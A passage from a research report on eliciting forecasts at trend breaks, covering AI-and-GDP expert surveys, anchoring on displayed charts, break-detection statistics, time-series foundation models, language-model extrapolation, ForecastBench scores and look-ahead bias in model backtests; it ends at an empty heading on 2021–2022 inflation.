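*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Every participant saw a chart of past values with each economic question. The survey's three scenarios described what AI could do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate one, it handles nearly all jobs of up to five days. In the rapid one, no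 freelance engineer can outperform it, and robots do household chores faster than most people.

The table gives the economists' average probabilities and their median forecasts of annual GDP growth. Growth over the previous five years had averaged 2.4%.

| Scenario | Probability | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
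| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The overall forecast for 2025–2029 is almost the same as the last value on the chart. Even the AI specialists forecast less growth than some people in the industry do. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have anchored too heavily on the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

The economists' answers are at least consistent with one another, since weighting the three scenario forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast. So if the chart anchored the economists, it must also have affected their scenario forecasts, which they made while looking at the same chart.

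The low probability of the rapid scenario explains little. Doubling it to 28%, and shrinking the other two in proportion, would raise the weighted average only to 2.6%. On these figures, even an economist certain of rapid progress would forecast 3.3%. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey, but the median overall growth forecast was still 2.5%. The two panels had different members, so this is only supporting evidence.

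The forecasts stayed near the trend mainly because economists expected even very capable AI to add less than a percentage point to growth. In their written reasons, many compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the working paper, adds that some economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had.

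These reasons would be just as good without a chart, which counts against simple anchoring. But people can also find reasons for a number after a chart has suggested it. The superforecasters cited historical growth more than any other factor, and nobody knows whether they would have done so without seeing it charted. Finding out would have required a randomly assigned group that answered without the chart.

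The dates also pushed the first set of forecasts towards the trend. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth period ends at the beginning of that year. Someone who expected AI to reach the rapid level in mid-2030 had good reason to forecast fairly ordinary growth until then. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are a better test because the economy would have had 15 years to respond. The AI specialists' median for those years was 3.0% overall and 5.3% in the rapid scenario, while the economists' was 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. Both groups saw the same chart, so their beliefs about AI's effects must account for much of the difference.

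Asking for a median can also hide a possible break. Suppose an economist accepts the probabilities in the table but thinks growth would be 30% a year in the rapid scenario, a figure some researchers have discussed. The average outcome would be about 6%, but the median would be about 2.6%, because 86% of the probability lies in the two ordinary scenarios.

A high percentile reveals more. The economists' median 90th percentile for overall growth was 4.0%, so the typical economist saw a 10% chance of growth above that. Someone who thought explosive growth had a 14% chance would have had to give a much higher number.

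Conditional forecasts fail when people give inconsistent answers. The overall forecast should lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts, but for growth in 2025–2029, 106 of the 401 members of the public gave an overall forecast outside that range. Karger and colleagues removed those answers. They emailed the specialists and superforecasters about inconsistencies and let them revise, and the revisions changed the group medians only slightly.

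Some people were inconsistent in a less obvious way. They gave the rapid scenario a substantial probability and a wide range of outcomes, then gave an overall range too narrow to contain them. After fitting curves to each person's answers for 2030 growth, the researchers had to drop 38% of the public's forecasts and 17% of the superforecasters' for this reason. The curve fitting may have caused some of these inconsistencies, but the rest suggest that people can consider a break possible and then leave it out of their overall forecast.

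Forecasters can also interpret the same scenario differently. The rapid scenario combined software, science, art and robotics, and participants who departed from the description usually imagined faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. An organiser who cares about one series can avoid some of this confusion by defining the scenario as a break in that series, such as "growth averages more than 4%". But forecasters then have less reason to think about what might cause the break.

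### Asking for the chance of a break

A more direct remedy is to define a trend break and ask how likely it is. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that did this for AI progress. The participants were 8 people experienced in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters.

The pilot measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. On a logarithmic chart, that growth would make the line three times as steep for two years.

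This is a good model for such questions because it states how large the break must be, how long it must last and when it must happen by. If an organiser asks only whether "the trend will change", one forecaster may imagine a small wobble and another a drastic change.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The difference matters a lot when the break would be large. If the outcome would be 100 on trend and 300 after a break, the average outcome is 140 with a 20% chance of a break and 116 with an 8% chance.

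Participants also gave the probability under several conditions. When asked to assume that tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%. The two groups had apparently disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that capable. Assuming a better-than-human score on a set of day-long research tasks hardly changed either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected AI to reach such a score by 2027, so a condition is only useful if forecasters are unsure whether it will come true.

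Conditional forecasts did not resolve every disagreement. Participants also estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split.

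With 18 participants, a median depends on the answers of one or two people, and METR warns that some participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The pilot also had no group that forecast without answering the question about acceleration. So the pilot shows that people will give a probability for a carefully defined break, but it doesn't show that doing so improves their other forecasts.

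The probabilities may be wrong too. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy*, a study of 38 questions from an earlier tournament on long-term risks, found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate and that both underestimated AI progress. An organiser can find out how often similar series have broken in the past and show forecasters that figure after they give their own estimates.

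The order matters because a displayed probability can itself become an anchor. Before participants in the GDP survey gave their probabilities, they read that an earlier expert panel had put the moderate scenario at 47.9% and the rapid one at 22.3%. The economists then gave the moderate scenario an average of 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. They clearly didn't just copy the panel, but without a group that never saw its figures, it is impossible to tell how much those figures influenced them.

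### A statistical forecast beside the chart

An organiser can also print a forecast calculated from the past data beside the chart, so that the forecaster only has to decide whether to change it. This should suit a series that special events occasionally disturb, because software is good at continuing a regular pattern and people may know about an event that isn't in the data.

Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, studied whether giving people a statistical forecast improves their judgement when events like sales promotions interrupt a regular series. Goodwin's *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) summarises earlier research, which found that people change reliable statistical forecasts when they don't need to and ignore others that would have helped them.

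Company planners show the same habit. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies where planners routinely adjusted the forecasts. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

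A planner probably needs a definite reason, such as a new customer, to make a large change, whereas a small change may just be a reaction to noise. An organiser could therefore make the statistical forecast the default answer and ask for a written reason for any change. This is an inference from the companies' records, which don't show how forecasters on a survey panel would behave.

De Baets and Harvey tested how good a statistical forecast has to be to help. Participants forecast sales from charts of past sales disturbed by promotions. Their forecasts were too low for promotion periods and too high for normal ones, apparently biased towards the average of the whole chart. In the first experiment, seeing crude statistical forecasts that ignored the coming promotions improved accuracy, and removing the effects of past promotions from the data beforehand made no difference. In the second,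 statistical forecasts that took full account of the promotions almost eliminated the biases and cut random error by 20%.

The crude forecasts helped by reducing the scatter in people's answers, but they left the biases in place. Suppose a promotion will bring sales of 150, and people's forecasts average 140 with a standard deviation of 20. The expected squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a crude forecast cuts the standard deviation to 15 without changing the average, the error falls to 325. If a better forecast removes the bias and cuts the standard deviation by 20%, to 16, the error falls to 256.

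Showing forecasters a statistical forecast that continues the old trend can increase their error at a trend break. Suppose the true value is 180. Without the statistical forecast, their forecasts average 150 with a standard deviation of 20, so the expected squared error is 30² + 20² = 1,300. Seeing it might lower the average to 140 and the standard deviation to 15, which raises the error to 40² + 15² = 1,825. The forecasters now agree more closely, but their average is further from the true value, so an organiser who takes agreement as a sign of quality will be misled.

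A promotion is also easier to allow for than most breaks, because the company knows when it will happen and can roughly estimate the size of its effect from past promotions. De Baets and Harvey make a similar point in *Incorporating external factors into time series forecasts*, which classifies external events by their own properties and by their effects on a series. When nobody knows whether a break will come or how large it would be, no statistical forecast can fully account for it.

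An organiser does best to show two calculations with their assumptions. For a quantity that stands at 100 and doubles every year, the calculations for a year from now could be "200 if it keeps doubling every year" and "141 if the doubling time lengthens to two years". Showing two figures makes it harder to mistake either for the official answer. No experiment in this report tested such a pair, and forecasters may choose the midpoint.

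### Facts about the series and help from an assistant

There is little reason to expect much from only telling forecasters how noisy a series is and what kind of pattern it follows. In the earlier experiments on regime changes and persistence, people who had these facts still misjudged the series.

The facts may be more useful if the organiser works out what they mean for the latest point. Suppose a new figure is 8 below the trend line and the standard deviation of the noise is 9. The organiser could give forecasters the standard deviation, or tell them that noise alone puts a figure at least that far below the line about once in five periods. If the standard deviation were 3.8, it would happen less than once in fifty periods. Stating the frequency gives forecasters the comparison they tend to get wrong, but whether it would improve their forecasts is untested.

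An AI assistant can supply such information on request. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people could consult a language model while answering six forecasting questions. One group's assistant gave advice modelled on superforecasters' methods. The researchers designed another group's assistant to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened). A control group used a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

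Both of the stronger assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. It is surprising that the flawed one helped so much, because it neglects base rates, which is the opposite mistake to a forecaster clinging to the trend. But one question with unusual results had a large effect on the comparison. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. That suggests base rates matter, but a trial with only six questions is too small to show how much.

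The trial also can't show why the assistants helped, because the control group had a weaker model and got no numerical advice. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the assistants made the crowd's answers less diverse or mostly helped weaker forecasters.

Assistants have improved since then. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses of forecasting bots, estimates that the leading models gained about 0.9 points a month on a score that compares each forecaster with the others in a tournament. Better assistants will probably help more on ordinary questions. At a trend break, an assistant's usefulness depends on whether it extends the old trend, and if the whole panel consults the same assistant, its mistake will appear in everyone's forecast.

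### An order for the questions

The safest order is for forecasters to forecast without the history, then see the display and forecast again. Without the first forecast, an organiser can't work out how much weight they gave the trend. The question about a break comes last, because asking it suggests that a break may be coming and would change the second forecast. A random part of the panel could still answer it before seeing the display, to test whether the display lowers the probability they give to a break.

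Panelists should also give their second forecast before they see anyone else's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants forecast the risk of biological catastrophe before and after a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. After they saw the trial's results together with each other's forecasts, their answers were notably closer together. Either the results or the other forecasts could have caused this, so an organiser who wants to measure the effect of a chart has to show it separately from other people's forecasts.

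The table shows the procedure for an invented quantity that is now 50 and has risen by 10 a year. Forecasters estimate its value in three years, which would be 80 if the trend continued.

| Step | Example answer | Evidence or inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for a forecast before showing the history | 60 | Evidence that this makes the display's effect measurable; inference that it improves the final answer |
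| 2. Show the record, the latest value and the growth rate | | Evidence that people use such figures most when they know little about the series |
| 3. Ask for a second forecast | 78 | Evidence from before-and-after experiments |
| 4. Define a break and ask for its probability | 25% | Evidence that people can answer, from a pilot with 18 participants; inference that it helps |
| 5. Ask for a forecast if the trend holds and another if it breaks | 80 and 120 | Evidence that forecasts differ between scenarios; inference that combining them improves accuracy |

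In this example, the display moved the forecast 18 of the 20 points towards the trend, a weight of 0.9 on the trend. But the answers to the last two steps imply an average outcome of 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 120 = 90, which is 12 points above the second forecast. If the organiser scores squared error, the forecaster should see both 78 and 90 and choose between them. If the organiser wants a median, 78 is reasonable, but the published result should also include the 25% chance and the forecast of 120, because the median doesn't show that the forecaster thought a much higher value quite possible.

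Asking five questions instead of one takes longer, and the GDP survey already took participants eight hours on average. A panel with many questions could use the full sequence only for the series where a break would matter most, or give it to a random part of the panel. Random assignment would eventually let the organiser find out whether the extra questions make forecasts more accurate.

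## How statistical models and language models use the history they are given

In the experiment by O'Connor and colleagues, simple statistical models forecast better than people around discontinuities. But these breaks make the models' forecasts worse too. Most of the models describe a whole history with one average, one growth rate or one fixed relationship between each value and the next, and no single set of numbers fits the data both before and after a break.

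Suppose a series varies around 100 for 30 periods and then around 130 for 10. The overall average is 107.5, which matches neither level. Another common model, fitted before the break, might use an average of 100 and assume that half of any deviation from it carries over to the next period. With the series at 130, it forecasts 115 for the next period and 107.5 for the one after. If the series stays around 130, the first forecast is about 15 too low, and the model will repeat that error every period because it keeps predicting a return toward 100.

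Refitting the carry-over rule to all 40 values causes the opposite problem. Ten values in a row far above the average make deviations appear to hardly fade, so the refitted model forecasts a value close to the latest one. It overreacts to ordinary noise, much as people did in the persistence experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues.

### Finding the break

The Chow test checks for a break at a date the analyst chose beforehand. The analyst fits the model once to the whole series, then separately to the data before and after that date. Separate fits never leave larger errors, so the test asks whether they shrink the errors by more than chance would:

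F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Here S is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the separate fits, k is the number of coefficients in each fit and n is the number of values.

Suppose a series has 20 values, with an average of 100 in the first half, 106 in the second, and a standard deviation of 4 in each. The model is an average, so k is 1. The squared errors sum to 468 with a single average and 288 with separate averages, so F = (468 − 288)/(288/18) = 11.25. Without a break, F would exceed 4.41 only 5% of the time, so the test detects a break. If only the last two values came after the same jump, F would be about 4.05 and the test would miss it.

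An analyst who tests every date and keeps the largest F is more likely to get a high value by chance, so the threshold has to be roughly twice as high. The test would then need about six values after the jump in the example to detect it.

The Bai-Perron method can detect several breaks at unknown dates. It searches every way of dividing the series into segments of at least a minimum length, picks the division with the smallest total squared error, and tests whether each extra break reduces the error by more than chance would. Analysts often set the minimum at 15% of the data. In ten years of monthly figures, that is 18 months, so the method cannot place a break in the last year and a half, where a forecaster most needs to detect one.

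### How much old data to keep

An analyst who knows the date of a break still has to decide what to do with the data before it. The econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that keeping some of those data can give a smaller forecast error than discarding them all, because the extra data reduce the effect of noise, and this can outweigh the bias they add towards the old regime.

If the analyst averages m values from after the break and p from before it, the expected squared error in estimating the new level is

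(d × p / (p + m))² + σ² / (p + m)

where d is the size of the jump and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The table uses five values from after the break and noise of 10.

| Old values kept | Error if the jump was 5 | Error if the jump was 10 | Error if the jump was 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 22 | 88 |
| 5 | 16 | 35 | 235 |
| 20 | 20 | 68 | 580 |

Keeping even one old value helps only if the jump is smaller than σ√(1 + 1/m), which is about 11 here. So old data are worth keeping when the break is about the size of the noise or smaller, but usually not when it stands out clearly on a chart. The analyst has to estimate the date and size of the jump from the same few recent values, which is difficult, so a common approach is to average forecasts from several windows.

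### Putting a forecast back on course

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied simple ways to correct a model whose forecasts have gone wrong without refitting it. One of these, the intercept correction, adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the example where the level moved from 100 to 130, the model forecast 115 and the actual value was 130, so the error was 15. Adding 15 raises the next forecast from 115 to 130, and adding it at every later step keeps the forecast there.

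The correction also copies the latest noise into the forecast. With noise of 10, it cuts the expected squared error from 325 to 200 if the level has shifted, but doubles it from 100 to 200 if it hasn't. Always correcting therefore lowers the average squared error only if the level has shifted in more than 44% of cases. Correcting by the average of the last four errors adds only 25 to the expected squared error when the level hasn't shifted, instead of 100, but the correction then takes four periods to reach full strength after a shift.

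When the slope changes, the fix is instead to restart the forecast from recent data. In the earlier invented series, growth slowed from 10 a period to 2, and the last three values were 132, 134 and 136. The true next value is 138, plus noise.

| Method | Forecast without noise | Expected squared error, noise of 1 | Expected squared error, noise of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the old line | 170 | 1,025 | 1,105 |
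| Latest value plus the old rise | 146 | 66 | 226 |
| Latest value plus the latest rise | 138 | 6 | 486 |

Restarting from the latest value removes most of the error in both cases. Also copying the latest rise reduces the error further only when the noise is below 4, because a single rise contains the noise of two observations. An organiser who prints an extrapolation beside a chart faces the same choice.

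### Models pretrained on many series

A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained on a very large number of series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that the user can give it the history of a new series and get a forecast without fitting anything. The user still decides how much history to supply, but supplying a lot seems to do little harm. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the error of Google's TimesFM fell from 36% with 180 past values to 21% with 1,260, then rose slightly to 22.5% with 2,460. On financial series with a trend, the error of a forecast that averaged the history rose from 2.5% to 14.8% as the history grew, while the error of TiRex, another pretrained model, fell slightly.

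Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, ran a controlled test of how such models handle a break. They generated 7,200 series that no model could have seen. In one of the nine types, the level jumped by ten times the noise about 70% of the way through the history. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, forecast these series slightly more accurately than the classical methods did. In a later test with jumps of different sizes, the larger the jump, the larger its advantage over a standard automatic model.

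The difference in stated uncertainty was larger. The classical methods' 80% ranges contained the outcome at least 97% of the time, because the jump had inflated their estimates of the noise. TimesFM-3's ranges were about half as wide and contained the outcome 83% to 89% of the time. Because a jump of that size is obvious, the main test shows how well the methods adapt to a break but is weak evidence of how well they detect one. Google also trained the model partly on artificial series with level shifts, which may have given it an advantage.

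*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested three pretrained models on real breaks, using New Zealand's GDP from 1999 to 2024, a period that includes the financial crisis and Covid. The models lost accuracy during rapid shocks but recovered faster than classical ones. Average scores can hide such losses. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites an evaluation on traffic speeds in which the average error was 3 mph but errors were near 11 mph when traffic changed from one state to another.

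Pretrained models, like people, tend to underestimate exponential growth. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, gave three of them simple patterns that a basic regression could continue almost perfectly. Their forecasts leaned towards the historical average and flattened exponential growth. Further training on exponential series cut one model's errors on such growth by more than half, so the weakness isn't built into the design. But training the same model on all the test patterns at once produced only small gains.

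Models also make the opposite mistake. Ebrahim and colleagues gave three models the history of a series that had grown and then levelled off near 200. All three forecast a decline at horizons of up to 48 steps, and TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128, although the series stayed flat. On 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends, there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the model and the classical methods. A few series raised its average error because it extended recent movements much too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates.

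These models also make little use of warnings from outside the series. In an extreme test, Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Nvidia's future share price to Amazon's Chronos-2 model as a second input. Its error fell by only 6%, compared with 62% for a small linear model with 840 parameters. Telling a model where the break is may work better. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, found that this improved pretrained models' forecasts of infectious disease, and of market volatility around Federal Reserve announcements, without retraining. An organiser who knows the date of a policy change can give it to the model.

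### Does a language model extrapolate as people do?

Language models learn from text, much of it written by people who extrapolate trends. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, tested whether the models do the same. They took 1,283 contests from a website where people ranked ten stocks by expected return over the next week. For each contest, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the previous 12 weeks of returns for the same stocks, without naming them, and asked for the same ranking.

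Stocks that had done well in the last few weeks tended to do slightly worse the next week, but both people and GPT-4o ranked them higher. GPT-4o gave last week's return more than ten times as much weight as the return of the week before, while people gave it about three times as much. On a measure that combines how strongly forecasts respond to past returns with how much they favour recent ones, GPT-4o scored 38 and people scored 12. Some of this gap is expected, because people also had news about the companies and GPT-4o had only returns. For both people and GPT-4o, the part of the forecasts that came from extrapolation predicted returns in the wrong direction.

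The pattern persisted when the model was given 24 weeks of data, when it was shown price charts, and when the returns were relabelled as changes in cash flow. It also appeared in weeks after the model's training data ended, so it didn't depend on these returns being in the training data.

Chen and colleagues then varied the persistence of simulated market returns, much as Afrouzi and colleagues had done with people. The model's weight on the latest month's return was 6.6 when returns strongly tended to continue, 6.4 when they were unrelated from month to month, and 5.9 when they strongly tended to reverse. The model extrapolated almost equally whether or not the history supported it, whereas people in the earlier experiments noticed some of the difference between series.

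Telling the model to avoid human biases did little. The best prompt, which included a summary of research showing that investors extrapolate too much, cut the weight the model put on the latest return by about 30%, from 9.2 to 6.2. Other models of the period gave similar forecasts, but all of them are well behind those available in late 2026, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Removing the history from the prompt would show more directly what a model does with it. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) comes close to this test. It had a language model combine the forecasts of experts in the European Central Bank's survey, and removed parts of the model's instructions one at a time. The gain in accuracy was smallest without the part about trends. The gain was statistically significant only with the full prompt, but that isn't enough to support the paper's conclusion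 that every part was essential. The estimated gain was also positive with the shorter prompts, and the difference between them and the full prompt could be chance.

### Irrelevant numbers in a prompt

Language models also respond to irrelevant numbers. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which answered each of nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts. But when the total of two dice appeared before the description of a shoplifting case, changing the total changed the average sentence implied by the model's answers.

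More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce anchoring in language models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models and found no reduction with any amount of extra reasoning. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five questions, but with so few questions the improvement could be chance. Checking only final answers can miss anchoring, because an anchor can shift a model's predictions while its final answer stays correct (*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, 2026).

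For displayed trends, it is more useful to measure whether a model treats informative and irrelevant numbers differently. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) has a design for this. The prompt attributes a high or a low number either to a random generator or to a reliable reference source. For each attribution, the researchers calculate

index = ln(estimate after the high number / estimate after the low number) / ln(high number / low number)

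Suppose the numbers are 50 and 200. If a model answers 90 and 110 when the numbers are random, the index is 20/150, or 0.13. All of that is anchoring, because random numbers carry no information. If the model answers 70 and 160 when the numbers come from the reliable source, the index is 90/150, or 0.60. The right index in that case depends on how reliable the source is.

### What ForecastBench gives its forecasters

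*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison of AI systems and people. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no model could have learned the answers in training. A new set, currently 500 questions, comes out every two weeks. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Software generates the other half from data series, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year than it is today.

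*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the information models are given with each question. A question from a data series comes with its current value as a baseline, but no trend. A market question comes with the market's probability from ten days before forecasts are due in the tournament version, but not in the baseline version. Forecasters earn a Brier score, the squared difference between their probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

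Some models copied the market price. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Copying was a good strategy because a market price, unlike last month's inflation figure, already reflects what traders know about a possible break.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August, compares the scores of ForecastBench's own models on the same questions with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Seeing the price helped them a lot, but submitting it unchanged would have scored higher still, at 70.9.

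By the same analysis, 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Those counts are slightly unfair to the forecasters because they use the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price they were shown. On the public leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) did no better than copying the price forecasters saw. Only two came close to beating the market convincingly: an AI system called Cassi, at 76.6 on the index, and the median of the superforecasters, who had also seen prices, at 75.6.

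Those two scores are central to the Forecasting Research Institute's argument, published in July 2026, that AI has probably reached parity with superforecasters. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Bastani and colleagues had extended the past rate of improvement and projected parity for November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

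Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of equality when the data are thin. The superforecasters' result on market questions rests on 57 questions from a single round in July 2024, which together carry as much weight in their overall score as 521 questions from data series. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone, although teams usually do better, and hardly updated their forecasts. That is a fair objection to treating the 2024 score as the best people can do. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

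Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and relied heavily on market-based figures. Good Judgment argues that such a system will move whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting. The test covers one kind of decision, but it shows that a forecaster that gives a displayed number almost full weight can hardly improve on that number.

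Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The scale had shifted because the pool of questions had become harder. A forecaster looking at a chart of the index would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters had become less accurate.

### Why backtests on past breaks mislead

A language model trained on text written after a trend break may already have learned what happened next, so asking it to forecast from the data available in, say, late 2008 may not show how it behaves at a break. Researchers often tell the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, checks whether models follow that instruction.

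Eliseev and Seleznev gave three open-weight models the latest US interest rate, inflation and GDP growth, and asked for forecasts a year ahead, for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. The prompt told the model not to use knowledge from the three years before the forecast date, apart from the figures supplied. A second prompt contained the same figures and the same limit on knowledge, but gave the date as February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should produce the same spread of forecasts for both prompts, so they ran each one 100 times and compared the results.

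All three models failed, and the gaps were widest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The table shows two of the cases.

| | November 2008 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth supplied | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Inflation supplied | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Interest rate supplied | 1% | 0% |
| Forecasts with the real date | Lower for all three quantities, usually citing a recession | Higher growth, citing a recovery from Covid |
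| Forecasts with the 2030 date | Higher, with more concern about inflation | Lower growth |

In a backtest, the forecasts made with real dates would appear to show skill at spotting a trend break, even though the date alone revealed it. The models' explanations seldom made this clear, but one for an inflation forecast dated August 2008 cited the collapse in oil prices that came later that year.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a model used its knowledge of the outcome, since it might respond to the date for some other reason. Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for many future dates and mostly found much smaller gaps, although one model's growth forecasts depended on the month. They tested only one style of prompt and no reasoning models, so newer systems may do better.

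A model would have an unfair advantage in a backtest even if it did not use the outcome. Its training text describes the economy of 2008, for example, in detail, including policy debates and company news, but it has no such background for next year. When Eliseev and Seleznev moved the knowledge limit up to the forecast date, the models openly used that background.

Time-series models have a similar problem. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a review of 401 datasets used to test them, which found that only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data.

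Several safeguards can keep a model from relying on remembered outcomes, but each has a limitation. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes benchmarks that restrict models to documents from before a cutoff date, which controls what a model can look up but not what it learned in training. Removing names and dates, as Chen and colleagues did, helps unless the figures are distinctive enough to identify the period. Simulated series can't be remembered from training, but they come without news. Questions about the future avoid the problem entirely, but they test how a model handles breaks only if a break occurs.

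## What forecasters did at known breaks outside AI

A language model's forecast of a past break is weak evidence of its forecasting skill if its training text described the outcome. People who recorded their forecasts beforehand could not have known the outcome. We can score their forecasts against two baselines that require no judgement: a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value, and a trend line, which extends the earlier data.

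### Social attitudes in the first pandemic year

In spring 2020, the Forecasting Collaborative asked teams of social scientists to forecast up to twelve monthly measures of American society from May 2020 to April 2021 (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). The measures included support for the two main parties, life satisfaction, the mood of Twitter posts, and racial and gender bias on psychological tests. The 86 teams received 39 months of data, ending in March 2020, and typed their forecasts into a spreadsheet that plotted them next to the past values. In a second round that autumn, 120 teams received 45 months of data and forecast November 2020 to April 2021.

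The main score divides a team's average error by the error that a "same as last month" forecast would have had on the historical data. If a measure used to move by 0.5 a month and a team was off by 1.5, the team's score is 3. A score above 1 in a pandemic year doesn't necessarily mean a team forecast badly, because the historical data came from a calmer period.

Simple forecasts for the same months make a fairer comparison. The organisers used the average of the past data, a straight line fitted to a randomly chosen stretch of it, and a random walk, which starts from the last value and adds changes like those seen before. The teams reliably beat all three on only one of the twelve measures in the first round and on five in the second. This is a hard test because nobody could know in advance which simple forecast would do best. The teams did better than the average of the three on three measures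 in the first round and seven in the second. Overall, 802 members of the public who saw the same data did about as well as the scientists, though the scientists were more accurate on four measures.

The Forecasting Collaborative suspected that the teams had anchored on the last few points of the chart. Forecasts usually get worse further into the future, but in the first round the average error score fell from 3.16 for the first six months to 2.59 for the last six. Many of the measures had shifted sharply when the pandemic began and then drifted back, so a forecast that stayed near the pre-pandemic values was badly wrong at first and less wrong later.

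That pattern doesn't show why teams forecast as they did, since a team that had no idea which way a pandemic would push life satisfaction could also sensibly have stayed near the recent figures. Using past data seems to have helped, as the roughly 42% of first-round forecasts that relied on intuition or theory alone were less accurate than those that used past data. But the teams chose their own methods, so the better forecasters may just have been more likely to use data. Explicitly allowing for Covid-19 made no reliable difference to accuracy.

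Teams that took part in both rounds forecast November 2020 to April 2021 more accurately in the second, after they had seen data from the first pandemic months. Their average score fell from 2.54 to 1.99. The Forecasting Collaborative attributes the improvement to the new data rather than to forecasting less far ahead, because errors in the first round hadn't grown with distance. But the early months of that round were also the most disrupted, which could have hidden an effect of distance, so forecasting less far ahead may explain part of the improvement.

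### Inflation in 2021 and 2022

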